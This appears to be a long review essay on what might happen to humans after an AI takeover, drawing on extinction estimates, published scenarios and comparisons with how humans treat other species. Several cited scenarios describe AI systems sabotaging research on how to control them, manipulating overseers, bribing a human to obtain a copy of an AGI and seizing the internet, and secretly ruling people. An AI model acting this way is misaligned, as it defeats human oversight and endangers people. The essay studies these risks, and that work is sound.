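Greenblatt gives numerical estimates in the 2025 notes, which he describes as low-effort work on a very speculative topic. The estimates assume that a takeover has happened, and he defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of it. People whom the AI changes beyond recognition without their consent count as dead, and so do people it uploads against their will, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Consensual uploads count as alive. He therefore treats forced replacement much as Soares does, so his lower estimate of extinction does not come from a looser definition of survival.

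He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI is at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, whether by its own preferences or by some kind of trade, and a 20% chance that slight motivation is not enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance, which he rounds to 70%, that the AI has slight motivation and that it is enough. He also gives a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping humans alive. Large motivation would usually be enough, so he lowers the 20% chance of insufficient motivation to 15%, which raises the chance of sufficient motivation to about 72%. Human survival is slightly more likely still because the AI might not want rapid expansion at all.

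This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He puts expected deaths from expansion at around 30% of all people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points of that, cases in which a large fraction dies contribute 7, and cases in which fewer people die contribute about 7.

Next he considers an AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are so prominent in training that an AI might end up with strong, strange preferences about them. Another party might also pay it to harm people as part of a threat. He thinks this is unlikely, and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

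Finally, the takeover itself could kill people. Weaker systems would have more reason to kill, because they would be less sure of winning. Failed attempts might also kill many people, and the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that, assuming industrial expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover would kill about 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of causing extinction.

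The three extinction figures, 15%, 4% and 5%, add up to 24%, and he gives the total as about 25%. Strictly, the 5% applies only to cases where expansion has not already caused extinction. Treating the causes as independent gives slightly over 22%, but the inputs are too rough for this difference to matter. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which is about 26% of people when weighted by that 75%. Adding the 25% from extinction brings expected deaths to about half of all living people.

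The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of at least slight care. The commenter who doubted the aliens shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put this chance at no more than 10–15%, with about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5–10% for aliens. The table changes only this figure in Greenblatt's estimate and treats the causes of extinction as independent. In the middle column, as in his estimate, industrial expansion causes extinction in a little over half of the cases where care is absent or fails. The right-hand column takes literally his statement that an AI with full power and no motive to spare humans would kill them all, so it counts extinction from expansion in every case where care is absent.

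| Chance of slight care | Extinction, keeping Greenblatt's share | Extinction, if every uncaring AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 37% | 54% |
| 12% (within the commenter's range) | 53% | 89% |

So two people can accept nearly all of Greenblatt's reasoning, differ on one number that nobody knows how to measure, and disagree about whether takeover makes extinction unlikely or almost certain. One person's estimates can change almost as much. Another commenter on Soares's post first put the chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then at about a third after more thought, and later at perhaps 20%. Greenblatt's estimate is most useful as a list of what would have to be true for people to live or die. Unless one can defend a very low chance that the AI would care about people, it gives good reason to reject the view that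 takeover makes extinction almost certain, but much weaker reason to believe in 25% over 10% or 50%.

### What the behaviour of today's models can show

Existing language models seem like an obvious source of evidence for better estimating the chance that an AI that took over would care about humans. They are the closest existing systems to such an AI, and in ordinary use they mostly treat people considerately. This is some evidence that it would care slightly, and it makes it harder to think of future systems as minds drawn at random from all possible minds, with no more interest in humans than in any other arrangement of matter.

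A model that answers questions about human lives is in a very different position from an AI that has just taken over the world. The model gives up nothing by saying that people matter, its developers have rewarded it for considerate answers, and it is choosing among a few options that someone else has provided. An AI with full control would have vastly more options, including many that nobody thought to ask about, such as replacing people with something it liked better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against inferring from 95% nice behaviour that an AI is 95% nice and will set aside a decent share of the future for humans, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour during training.

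Greenblatt's 85% is conditional on takeover, which means it applies to AI systems that have already acted egregiously against their developers' intentions. A model that behaves well because it has good values is less likely to be in that group, so the models that seize power may be less kind than the good conduct of models in general suggests.

A preference that an AI expresses in a quick answer may also not last through a long plan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system chooses to keep humans alive 95% of the time. If it must make that choice independently at 20 points during its expansion, and a single lapse is fatal, humans survive about 36% of the time. With 100 such points, they survive less than 1% of the time. Humans would be far more likely to survive if the system made one firm commitment at the start and kept to it, but a short exchange with a language model cannot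 show which kind of system it would become.

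## Written scenarios in which humans survive without power

Several writers have written scenarios, or detailed accounts of one possible future, that describe how people might live and how long they might last if an AI spared them. Numerical estimates of whether an AI would spare people give little information about either. In some scenarios people live under AI rule indefinitely, while in others they live comfortably for a few years and then die.

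### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show how each step in a chain of events could plausibly follow from the one before, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks an outcome is impossible because they cannot see how it would happen. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell five stories in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They present the stories as avoidable possibilities, and wrote them because people who hear warnings about extinction often reply "But how?"

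A scenario cannot show how likely its chain of events is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1%. Adding detail therefore tends to make a story more vivid but less probable. Many different stories can have the same ending, though, so the ending may be likely even if each story is unlikely. A far-fetched step is therefore a good reason to doubt the story but only a weak reason to doubt its ending.

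In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) try harder than most scenario writers to predict accurately. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but they compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They consider their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. The events that decide whether humans survive come after 2026 and depend on the plans of AI systems more capable than any person, so the careful preparation gives little reason to trust that part of the scenario.

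### Tegmark's three keepers

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes them for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank Tegmark co-founded. In three of the futures, humans survive under an AI that could overrule them on anything.

In the *zookeeper* future, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Under the *benevolent dictator*, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is good. The AI has ended disease, poverty and crime, and has divided Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as religious, hedonistic and wildlife sectors. The *protector god* is an AI that intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt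 it exists.

| | Who decides | What humans may do | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zookeeper** | The AI | Live as the AI keeps them | No, and they know it |
| **Benevolent dictator** | The AI sets worldwide rules, and each sector makes its own laws | Choose a sector and live as they like there, within the worldwide rules | No, because the rules forbid the means of doing so |
| **Protector god** | People, except where the AI secretly intervenes | Almost anything, as far as they can tell | No, and many do not know there is anything to reverse |

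People live far better in some of these futures than in others, but they couldn't end the arrangement in any of them. In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship, the AI bans weapons, evading surveillance and building a rival superintelligence, all of which people would need to overthrow it. They have political power over the laws of their own sector, but not over whether the AI rules them. Tegmark expects some of them to be dissatisfied, perhaps because they want more children than the AI allows, resent the surveillance, or find their lives hollow.

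The protector god is the hardest of the three to classify because human power depends on how much it intervenes. If it only prevents one nuclear war a century, human decisions still shape nearly all of history, and humanity is barely disenfranchised in Bales's sense. If it secretly adjusts every election, people are about as powerless as the zoo's inhabitants. People could not tell which of these two worlds they lived in. Tegmark's *gatekeeper* is an openly limited version that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Humans decide nearly everything else, but technological progress stalls forever.

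Tegmark offers these futures mainly so that readers can ask which they would want. They describe how things might end up, and describing a future in which an AI keeps humans in a zoo gives no reason to expect it to go on keeping them. A scenario that gave such a reason would have to explain how people lost power and what happens to them next.

### How people could lose power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose power without any AI seizing it. The paper observes that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, and offers two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate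 steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

One scenario begins with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and most customers have money because their own work is useful to others. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, displaced workers might have no other work to move to.

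Firms that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to firms that did not. Labour law would make this worse, because minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions apply to people but not to software. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so human skills could decline before the machines were ready. Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

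Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a more extreme result. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich through investments or government payments while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Entertainment might be almost free while food is unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of this path, from AI taking over jobs to people being unable to afford to survive.

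Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems produced, spread and consumed most of culture. An ideology hostile to humans could then spread among AI systems no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a cultural pattern that machines help spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting, though the actual harm was slight.

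States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so they have had reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government would lose little by ignoring voters. It would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them what the law was and how to change it.

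Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little political say, which looks a lot like relative disempowerment. But Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still thoroughly democratic, probably because it was a democracy before it found oil. If so, a state that stops needing its citizens may still serve them for a long time, provided its institutions are strong when that happens.

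These systems might correct each other, as when the state regulates the economy or voters restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the state also polices AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over how citizens understand the world. Giving voters more direct control would limit that power, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI-made culture had on voters.

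This process can happen without anyone planning it, and each AI system may be doing what its owner asked, so it would not be an AI takeover. The people left at the end would depend on many AI systems, none of which had decided to keep them alive, so they would have no one to appeal to. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live well and would have lost the means to secure them.

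*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a substantial assumption, because large numbers of hungry, angry people could do a lot of damage to an economy that still needed human technicians and guards. The scenario is more believable if people stay comfortable until they can no longer practically resist, as they would under relative disempowerment, where growing prosperity could hide their loss of influence. Competition could also keep AI development going, because a country that held back to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that did not.

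### Could property protect people who no longer work?

People who own land or shares can live without wages. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a family of views on which humans keep participating in the economy, even if only as owners of capital and consumers. Tegmark's *libertarian utopia* relies on this idea. Someone who owned a little land could lease part of it to robots that used it more productively, and live on the rent indefinitely. If the law protected such owners, even a small share of an enormous economy might be plenty to live on.

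Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, answers with the history of the European aristocracy. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Over the next one or two centuries they lost their dominance, and in many countries they lost it peacefully. Millidge argues that owners of today's capital would face similar problems:

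- The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. In an AI economy it might be computing power, AI systems or something that does not exist yet, and owning today's assets would not guarantee a share in it.
- Investors cannot simply buy a piece of everything. Much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders find hard to invest in, and some of those firms need little outside money.
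- Even if humans had a monopoly on capital, they could capture all the gains only by charging every user the most that user would pay. Nobody knows enough to do this in a fast-changing economy, so some of the gains would go to others, including independent AI agents.

Some commenters on Millidge's post objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the many families who lost their money in revolutions and land reforms. The disagreement is partly between absolute wealth and share of the economy. Suppose, for illustration, that humans start out owning everything, and that their wealth grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After a century they own less than 1% of the economy but are over 130 times richer. Millidge's argument is a good reason to expect relative disempowerment, but it does not show that anyone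 would starve.

People would starve only if the price of necessities rose faster than their income or if they lost their property altogether. Prices could outpace income for some people and not others. If AI systems bid up the price of land, landowners would benefit while everyone else paid more for food. Most people own very little land, so without redistribution, property might protect only a small and wealthy remnant.

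People could also lose their property rights, which depend on courts and police to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who worry that humans might become too weak to preserve these rights. One commenter on Millidge's post thought that a powerful AI that disliked the system would remove it. Another replied that armies and police forces are likely to build powerful AIs to defend the current system.

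The best objection to the comparison with the aristocracy also came from a commenter, who pointed out that the factory owners and workers of the Industrial Revolution were not trying to enrich the landowners. Humans with AI systems fully devoted to their interests could probably keep most of their capital. This seems right, but then property would protect people mainly if AI systems already did what people wanted.

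### Two stories in which the survivors die

One of the five stories by Critch and Tsimerman explicitly describes a surviving remnant of humanity. In this story, society confines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which outperforms humans at all essential economic work, to special facilities. AGI systems run companies from these facilities, and human employees carry out their instructions. A narrower AI that produces social media content has acquired a human-like desire to survive through imitating people. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who hands over a copy of the AGI. The two systems then take control of the internet and many of the world's robots.

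More than a few percent but fewer than half of humans side with the AI systems, and a large portion of humanity dies in the war that follows. The AI side wins and makes the survivors' lives pleasant and entertaining to avoid further conflict. Many of the survivors fall in love with AI systems. The survivors' rulers then secretly build enough robots to run the economy without people. The survivors do not notice, because they no longer have the power to investigate. Once the AI systems no longer need humans, they harvest all living things, including humans, as fuel and building materials for new machines.

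In another of the five stories, no one intends to kill humanity. Robots gain legal rights, become most of the world's consumers and voters, and find solar panels more profitable than farming. Most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy. This resembles the path Kulveit and colleagues describe, taken to its worst conclusion.

The race ending of *AI 2027* has a longer and happier middle. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a system called Agent-4, which likes succeeding at tasks and doing AI research. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most humans care about the preferences of insects. The company finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on how to control it. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to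 serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust mainly through good advice and skilful lobbying.

In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, but hardly anyone notices. The economy grows extremely fast in 2028, and the government follows Agent-5's advice and manages the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. Even suspicious people often become less wary after long conversations with Agent-5. Life now resembles life under Tegmark's protector god, because a hidden power is making things better while people feel that they are in charge. Unlike the protector god, Agent-5 does not aim to protect people, but they could not tell the difference.

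The American and Chinese systems then make a deal at humanity's expense and create a new AI that combines their interests. Its robot economy spreads until people are in the way, and in 2030 it kills them with biological weapons. It keeps scans of human brains and breeds human-like creatures that differ from humans roughly as corgis differ from wolves. These creatures sit in something like offices all day, approving of everything the AI does.

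The creatures give the AI the approval it was trained to seek, and they are much easier to please than people. They resemble the optimized replacements for humans that Soares predicts. Few people would accept these human-like creatures as a continuation of humanity, so the ending is an extinction even though the creatures survive.

### A lasting state or a stage before extinction?

In both stories, people live well while their cooperation is useful to the AI systems and die when it no longer is. But neither story shows that people who survive without power would normally meet this fate. *AI 2027* stipulates that Agent-4 has almost no concern for what people want. Critch and Tsimerman are less explicit, and their story has some tension in it, because the social media AI picks up a desire to survive by imitating people but apparently none of their concern for others. Keeping people alive would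 probably take very few resources, so even slight concern for them might lead the AI systems in either story to keep them alive in a reserve.

What decides the matter is whether anything replaces usefulness as a reason to keep people alive. For a remnant to last, most or all of the following would probably have to hold:

- **The keeper has a reason that does not expire.** Needing human workers and fearing a revolt both expire. Concern for people might not, and neither might a continuing payment from someone else.
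- **The reason survives changes in the keeper.** In *AI 2027*, power passes from Agent-4 to Agent-5 and then to a merged system within a few years. Each handover is a chance for a weak concern for humans to disappear.
- **Rivals do not displace the keeper,** or force it to use everything it has in a fight.
- **The AI economy's growth stops at the boundary.** The remnant needs land, clean air and sunlight, and it could lose them without anyone wanting it dead.
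- **The residents can cope with a failure.** If the keeper breaks down, they need the knowledge and tools to feed themselves.
- **People go on having enough children.**

The gradual scenario does badly on this list because no AI system has taken responsibility for keeping people alive. Tegmark's benevolent dictator and protector god do much better, but only because he describes them as having lasting good intentions.

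The last condition could fail without any violence. A contributor to a collection of expert views from the research centre Imagining the Digital Future suggests that humans might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling births out of their taxonomy to concentrate on more abrupt events, and apologize in case this is a mistake. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the last, and eight billion people would become about eight in thirty generations, or roughly 900 years. People in love with AI companions might well have fewer children than that. A keeper that respected people's choices might let this happen. To preserve the species, it might have to override them.

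A surviving remnant might last longer than a humanity that had kept control. A capable AI caretaker could prevent nuclear wars and pandemics and deflect asteroids. If it had a 1% chance each century of abandoning or losing the people in its care, and nothing else threatened them, they would have about a 37% chance of surviving for ten thousand years. A humanity in control that faced a 2% risk of extinction each century would have about a 13% chance. But it could work to lower that risk, while the remnant could do very little about its own.

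## What the treatment of other species suggests

Humans already control what happens to almost every other large animal, and several writers use that relationship to predict how people might fare under more capable machines. Unlike imagined scenarios in which AIs are the keepers, these comparisons can draw on data, some of it collected over decades.

### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do. People clear their forests, shoot them, or pay guards to stop the shooting. People have this power because they are more capable, mainly as a result of their intelligence, and they did not need to hate gorillas to gain it. If AI systems became more capable than people, human survival might likewise depend on what those systems chose to do, even if they had nothing against humans.

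The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In a commentary on AI risk, Campanella (2024) calls an intelligence that could marginalize humanity as plausible as human evolution itself. Human evolution shows that a more intelligent species can marginalize others, but it doesn't show when something similar might happen again or how likely that is.

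The argument shows how humans could become dependent, but not what would happen to them afterwards. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa had no say in either their decline or their recovery. Their number fell to about 250 in the early 1980s, largely because of poaching and farming, and then more than doubled with guards and vets protecting them.

Unlike gorillas, which had no part in designing humans, people design AI systems and can try to influence their motives. The evidence about animals also shows only how humans treat weaker creatures, so it applies to AI only to the extent that AI motives resemble human ones. Training on human writing gives some reason to expect a resemblance, but nobody knows how close it would be.

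### Dogs, cats and fish

Pets seem to have done much better than gorillas. In *The canine model of AGI* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that babies and dogs are already superhumanly good at manipulating people. Dogs get food, toys and surgery from humans by being lovable. People kept and bred the friendly dogs and tended to put down the nasty ones. Cowen expects something similar with chatbots. People will recommend the ones that please them, those will spread, and humans and chatbots will settle into an arrangement that benefits both.

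In this comparison, dogs stand for AI systems and humans are still the owners. It gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would turn on people, but little indication of how they would treat people if they did. It also depends on humans continuing to choose which systems spread. Dogs never gained control of their own breeding, but AI systems that had taken over would decide which systems spread. Selecting systems that please people is also not quite the same as selecting systems that care about them. *AI 2027* illustrates this with a system that wins trust by giving good advice while serving other ends.

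The comparison is less encouraging if the roles are reversed and humans are the dogs. Dogs in rich countries live well on average, but their owners decide where they live and often when they die. Owners also decide whether dogs have puppies, and Cowen himself mentions that people have spayed many of them.

Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, does put humans in the pet's position. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture given at Gresham College in London on 3 February, begins with his two dogs, who eat well, get good healthcare and do no chores. Their ancestors were wolves that lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and he thinks AI could domesticate people in the same gradual way, through comfort and convenience. He describes five lives that people might lead with AI:

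| | What the AI does | What people keep or lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | Orders the groceries, spots illness before symptoms appear and arranges company | They lose the habit of providing for themselves, and their choices narrow |
| **Cat** | Helps without supervising | They can still leave, refuse and ignore it |
| **Reptile** | Designs a structured environment | They choose freely, but only inside limits set for them |
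| **Bird** | Keeps them safe in a system too rigid to adapt | They keep their creativity and intelligence but have little room to use them |
| **Fish** | Engineers the whole environment | They stay healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong |

Jones is mostly concerned with present technology, such as sensors that monitor old people at home or software that tracks employees' moods. In an earlier lecture he argued that fear of a superintelligent takeover distracts from more immediate dangers. His remedy, which he calls human re-wilding, is for designers to intervene less. For example, his team gave older people playful displays of data about their home life to interpret themselves, rather than sending alerts to someone else.

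His five lives still help in thinking about a remnant, because they separate how well people live from whether they can refuse. A dog and a cat in the same house may be equally healthy, but only the cat can go out for the night. The cat's freedom is still limited, because the owner installed the cat flap and can lock it. A remnant whose keeper let people come and go would be in much the same position.

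### Which animals did well when humans took over

The combined mass of each group of mammals gives a rough picture of how humans have divided up the planet. In 2018, Bar-On and colleagues measured this mass as carbon, so that differences in water content would not matter. *Statistics to open your eyes* (Kull, 2019) quotes their figures of about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. Global Agriculture's *Humans have destroyed 83% of wild mammals, biomass census shows* gives the shares as 60% livestock, 36% human and 4% wild. Our World in Data puts the wild share at 5% and adds that the world's dogs weigh as much as all its wild land mammals.

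These shares are uncertain, but probably not enough to matter here. *Reply to Santini et al.* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defends a low estimate of the total weight of wild mammals against critics whose method gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species. Humans and livestock together weigh roughly a billion tonnes, so even the critics' figure is only about 5% of that.

The 83% figure for the loss of wild mammals is much less secure, because it depends on how many there were before humans spread. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* notes that Bar-On and colleagues themselves warned that this is very hard to estimate. By their estimates, the total weight of large land mammals, including humans, has risen about 4.5-fold. Human dominance increased this total, but nearly all of it is now people or animals that people use.

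Being useful to humans increased the numbers of some species without giving the animals good lives. The world's poultry together weigh far more than its wild birds, but a typical chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks in a crowded shed.

Most wild species have declined without dying out. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, estimates that wild vertebrates fell from nearly 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago to about 20 million tonnes in 2015, a drop of more than 90%. The count leaves out birds, amphibians and some sea mammals. Records list just under 700 vertebrate species, roughly 1% of those known to science, as having become extinct or extinct in the wild over the last 520 years. If AI systems treated humans as humans have treated the average vertebrate species, humanity would probably survive for at least a few centuries, in much smaller numbers.

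This is not very reassuring, because many surviving species are still declining and some extinctions went unrecorded. Most of the largest land mammals of the Americas and Australia disappeared long before the 520 years began, and human hunting was probably a major cause. The Neanderthals, the closest thing humans had to a rival, also disappeared long before then, although some of their genes survive in people today.

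Most wild species survive because people have not yet used the places where they live, and few survive because anyone cares about them. Rats and sparrows live among people in the spaces people leave unused. An AI economy that covered the whole planet might leave no unused space, and then only deliberate protection would help.

Horses show what can happen when a species that depends on being useful no longer is. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. Cars, trucks and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. Nobody set out to get rid of horses, but owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. Numbers later recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding, and a horse kept for riding today probably has an easier life than one that pulled a city tram.

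Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, and they can own property and vote. A worker who loses a job to a machine does not disappear. But these protections depend on institutions that people still control. If people lose that control, the comparison becomes more apt, because their numbers might then depend, as the horses' did, on what others want them for.

### Species that people keep alive

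Some species exist today only because people decided to keep them. Père David's deer had vanished from the wild in China by the nineteenth century and survived in the emperor's hunting park near Beijing. Floods and soldiers destroyed that herd around 1900. The species survived because European zoos had acquired some animals, and the Duke of Bedford had gathered 18 on his estate in England. His herd grew, and in the 1980s some of its descendants went back to China.

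The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a zoo in Hobart, Tasmania, in 1936, less than two months after the government gave the species legal protection. The deer survived because they had a second keeper when the first one failed, but a human remnant under a single AI system would have no second keeper.

A deliberate rescue can bring a species back from near extinction, as it did with the California condor. In 1982 only 22 condors were left. In 1987 biologists captured the last wild one, which brought the whole species, 27 birds, into captivity. There are now more than 500, and most live in the wild.

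Zoo staff achieved this by controlling nearly every part of the birds' lives. They took a pair's first egg so that the pair would lay another, and reared some chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors. All living condors descend from about 14 birds, so the staff used pedigrees to choose mates and kept carriers of a lethal form of dwarfism from breeding together. Condors swallow lead when they eat animals that hunters have shot, so field teams still trap free-flying birds, test their blood, and treat the ones with high levels. Without this help, the wild flocks would probably shrink again.

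A keeper that let humanity fall to a few dozen people and then wanted to restore it would face the same problem. Within a few generations everyone would be closely related, and letting people choose their own partners could endanger the population. With a few million people, the keeper would not need to control those choices. How much freedom individuals could safely have might therefore depend on how many people survived the takeover.

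Captivity can also change a species. Animals whose traits suit human care leave the most offspring there, even if those traits would harm them in the wild. Biologists studying steelhead trout in Oregon's Hood River found that each generation of hatchery rearing reduced the fish's later breeding success in the river by about 40%. At that rate, after two generations the fish would breed about a third as well as wild ones.

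Human generations are much longer, and a remnant population would change genetically only slowly if almost everyone survived to have children, unless its keeper chose who had them. Practical knowledge could disappear much faster. After 60 years without farming, hardly anyone in the reserve would know how to start again if the keeper failed.

### Do captive animals live longer?

Most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues compared more than 50 species in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (2016) and found that zoo animals outlived wild ones in 84% of them. The gain was largest for species that breed quickly and die young in the wild, because zoos protect animals from predators, hunger and disease. Long-lived, slow-breeding species gained less, and some may have had slightly shorter lives in zoos.

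Elephants are in the second group, and they have caused the most argument. Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, used records of over 4,500 elephants to compare females in European zoos with African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and with Asian elephants that worked in the Burmese logging industry. The median life spans, leaving out stillbirths and premature births, were:

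| | Zoo-born females | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **African** | 16.9 years | 56.0 years in Amboseli, or 35.9 if deaths caused by humans are included |
| **Asian** | 18.9 years | 41.7 years for captive-born females in the logging industry |

In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to its first birthday, compared with 83% in the logging industry. Clubb and colleagues thought stress, obesity or both were likely causes. Adult African elephants were doing better in zoos than before, but in 2005 their risk of death was still 2.8 times the risk of natural death among Amboseli females. In their manuscript's abstract, Clubb and colleagues wrote that Europe's zoo elephants would decline by about 10% a year if zoos relied on their own births under past conditions. At that rate, the population would halve in under seven years.

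This picture changed in July 2026, when ZSL (2026), the conservation charity that runs London Zoo, announced a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants. The researchers found that life expectancy was up to 21% higher for females and up to 44% higher for males in 1992–2024 than in 1960–1992. Survival in zoos now matches or exceeds that in two wild Kenyan populations and among Myanmar's timber elephants. *ZIMS in Research*, from Species360, which holds the records, links the gains to changes such as larger enclosures, better veterinary care and sand floors that are easier on elephants' feet.

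In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis disputes the comparison. He works for Born Free, which campaigns against keeping elephants in zoos, and ZSL has its own interest in defending zoos. He points out that the new study counts human-caused deaths among the wild African elephants. This matters because those deaths cut the median life span in Amboseli by 20 years in the 2008 data. He also notes that zoo-born calves are less likely to reach their first birthday than calves in the comparison populations, except for African males.

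Both sides may be right, because they are using different benchmarks. A zoo elephant may now live about as long as an elephant that has to avoid poachers, but not as long as one that people leave alone. Similarly, a human remnant might live longer in a reserve than outside it, among the machines of an expanding AI economy, but still be worse off than if no AI had taken over.

The move into captivity can itself be dangerous. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* reports that capture from the wild shortened the median life span of Myanmar's timber elephants by at least three years and sometimes by more than seven. Calves born in the camps are also at risk when handlers tame them at about age four. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* finds that the death rate rises by 55% for males and 66% for females between ages three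 and four, a peak not seen in wild African elephants.

Clubb and colleagues found that among Asian elephants in zoos, those born in captivity survived adulthood less well than those captured in the wild, although one might expect captivity to be easier for animals that have known nothing else. The harm seemed to come before birth or in early infancy.

People in rich countries already have most of what zoos offer animals, including regular food, vaccines and protection from predators. A keeper could extend their lives much further only by doing something zoos cannot, such as curing ageing. A superintelligent AI might well be able to do that, so the modest lifespan gains of long-lived zoo animals are a poor guide to how long people might live under its care.

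### What food and safety leave out

Polar bears in zoos live long but do not seem to live well. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances in human longevity* covers four species, including polar bears, and finds that females in zoos now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as wild ones. But CBS News, reporting on research published in 2003, says that captive polar bears spent an average of 25% of their time pacing, in enclosures about a millionth the size of their normal range. Pacing is a stereotypy, a repetitive behaviour with no obvious purpose, and is often a sign of poor welfare.

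In *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, Clubb and Mason (2003) investigated why some species, such as snow leopards, seem to thrive in captivity while others do badly. They found that the carnivore species that roam furthest in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their young. They concluded that zoos should either greatly improve how they keep such animals or stop keeping them.

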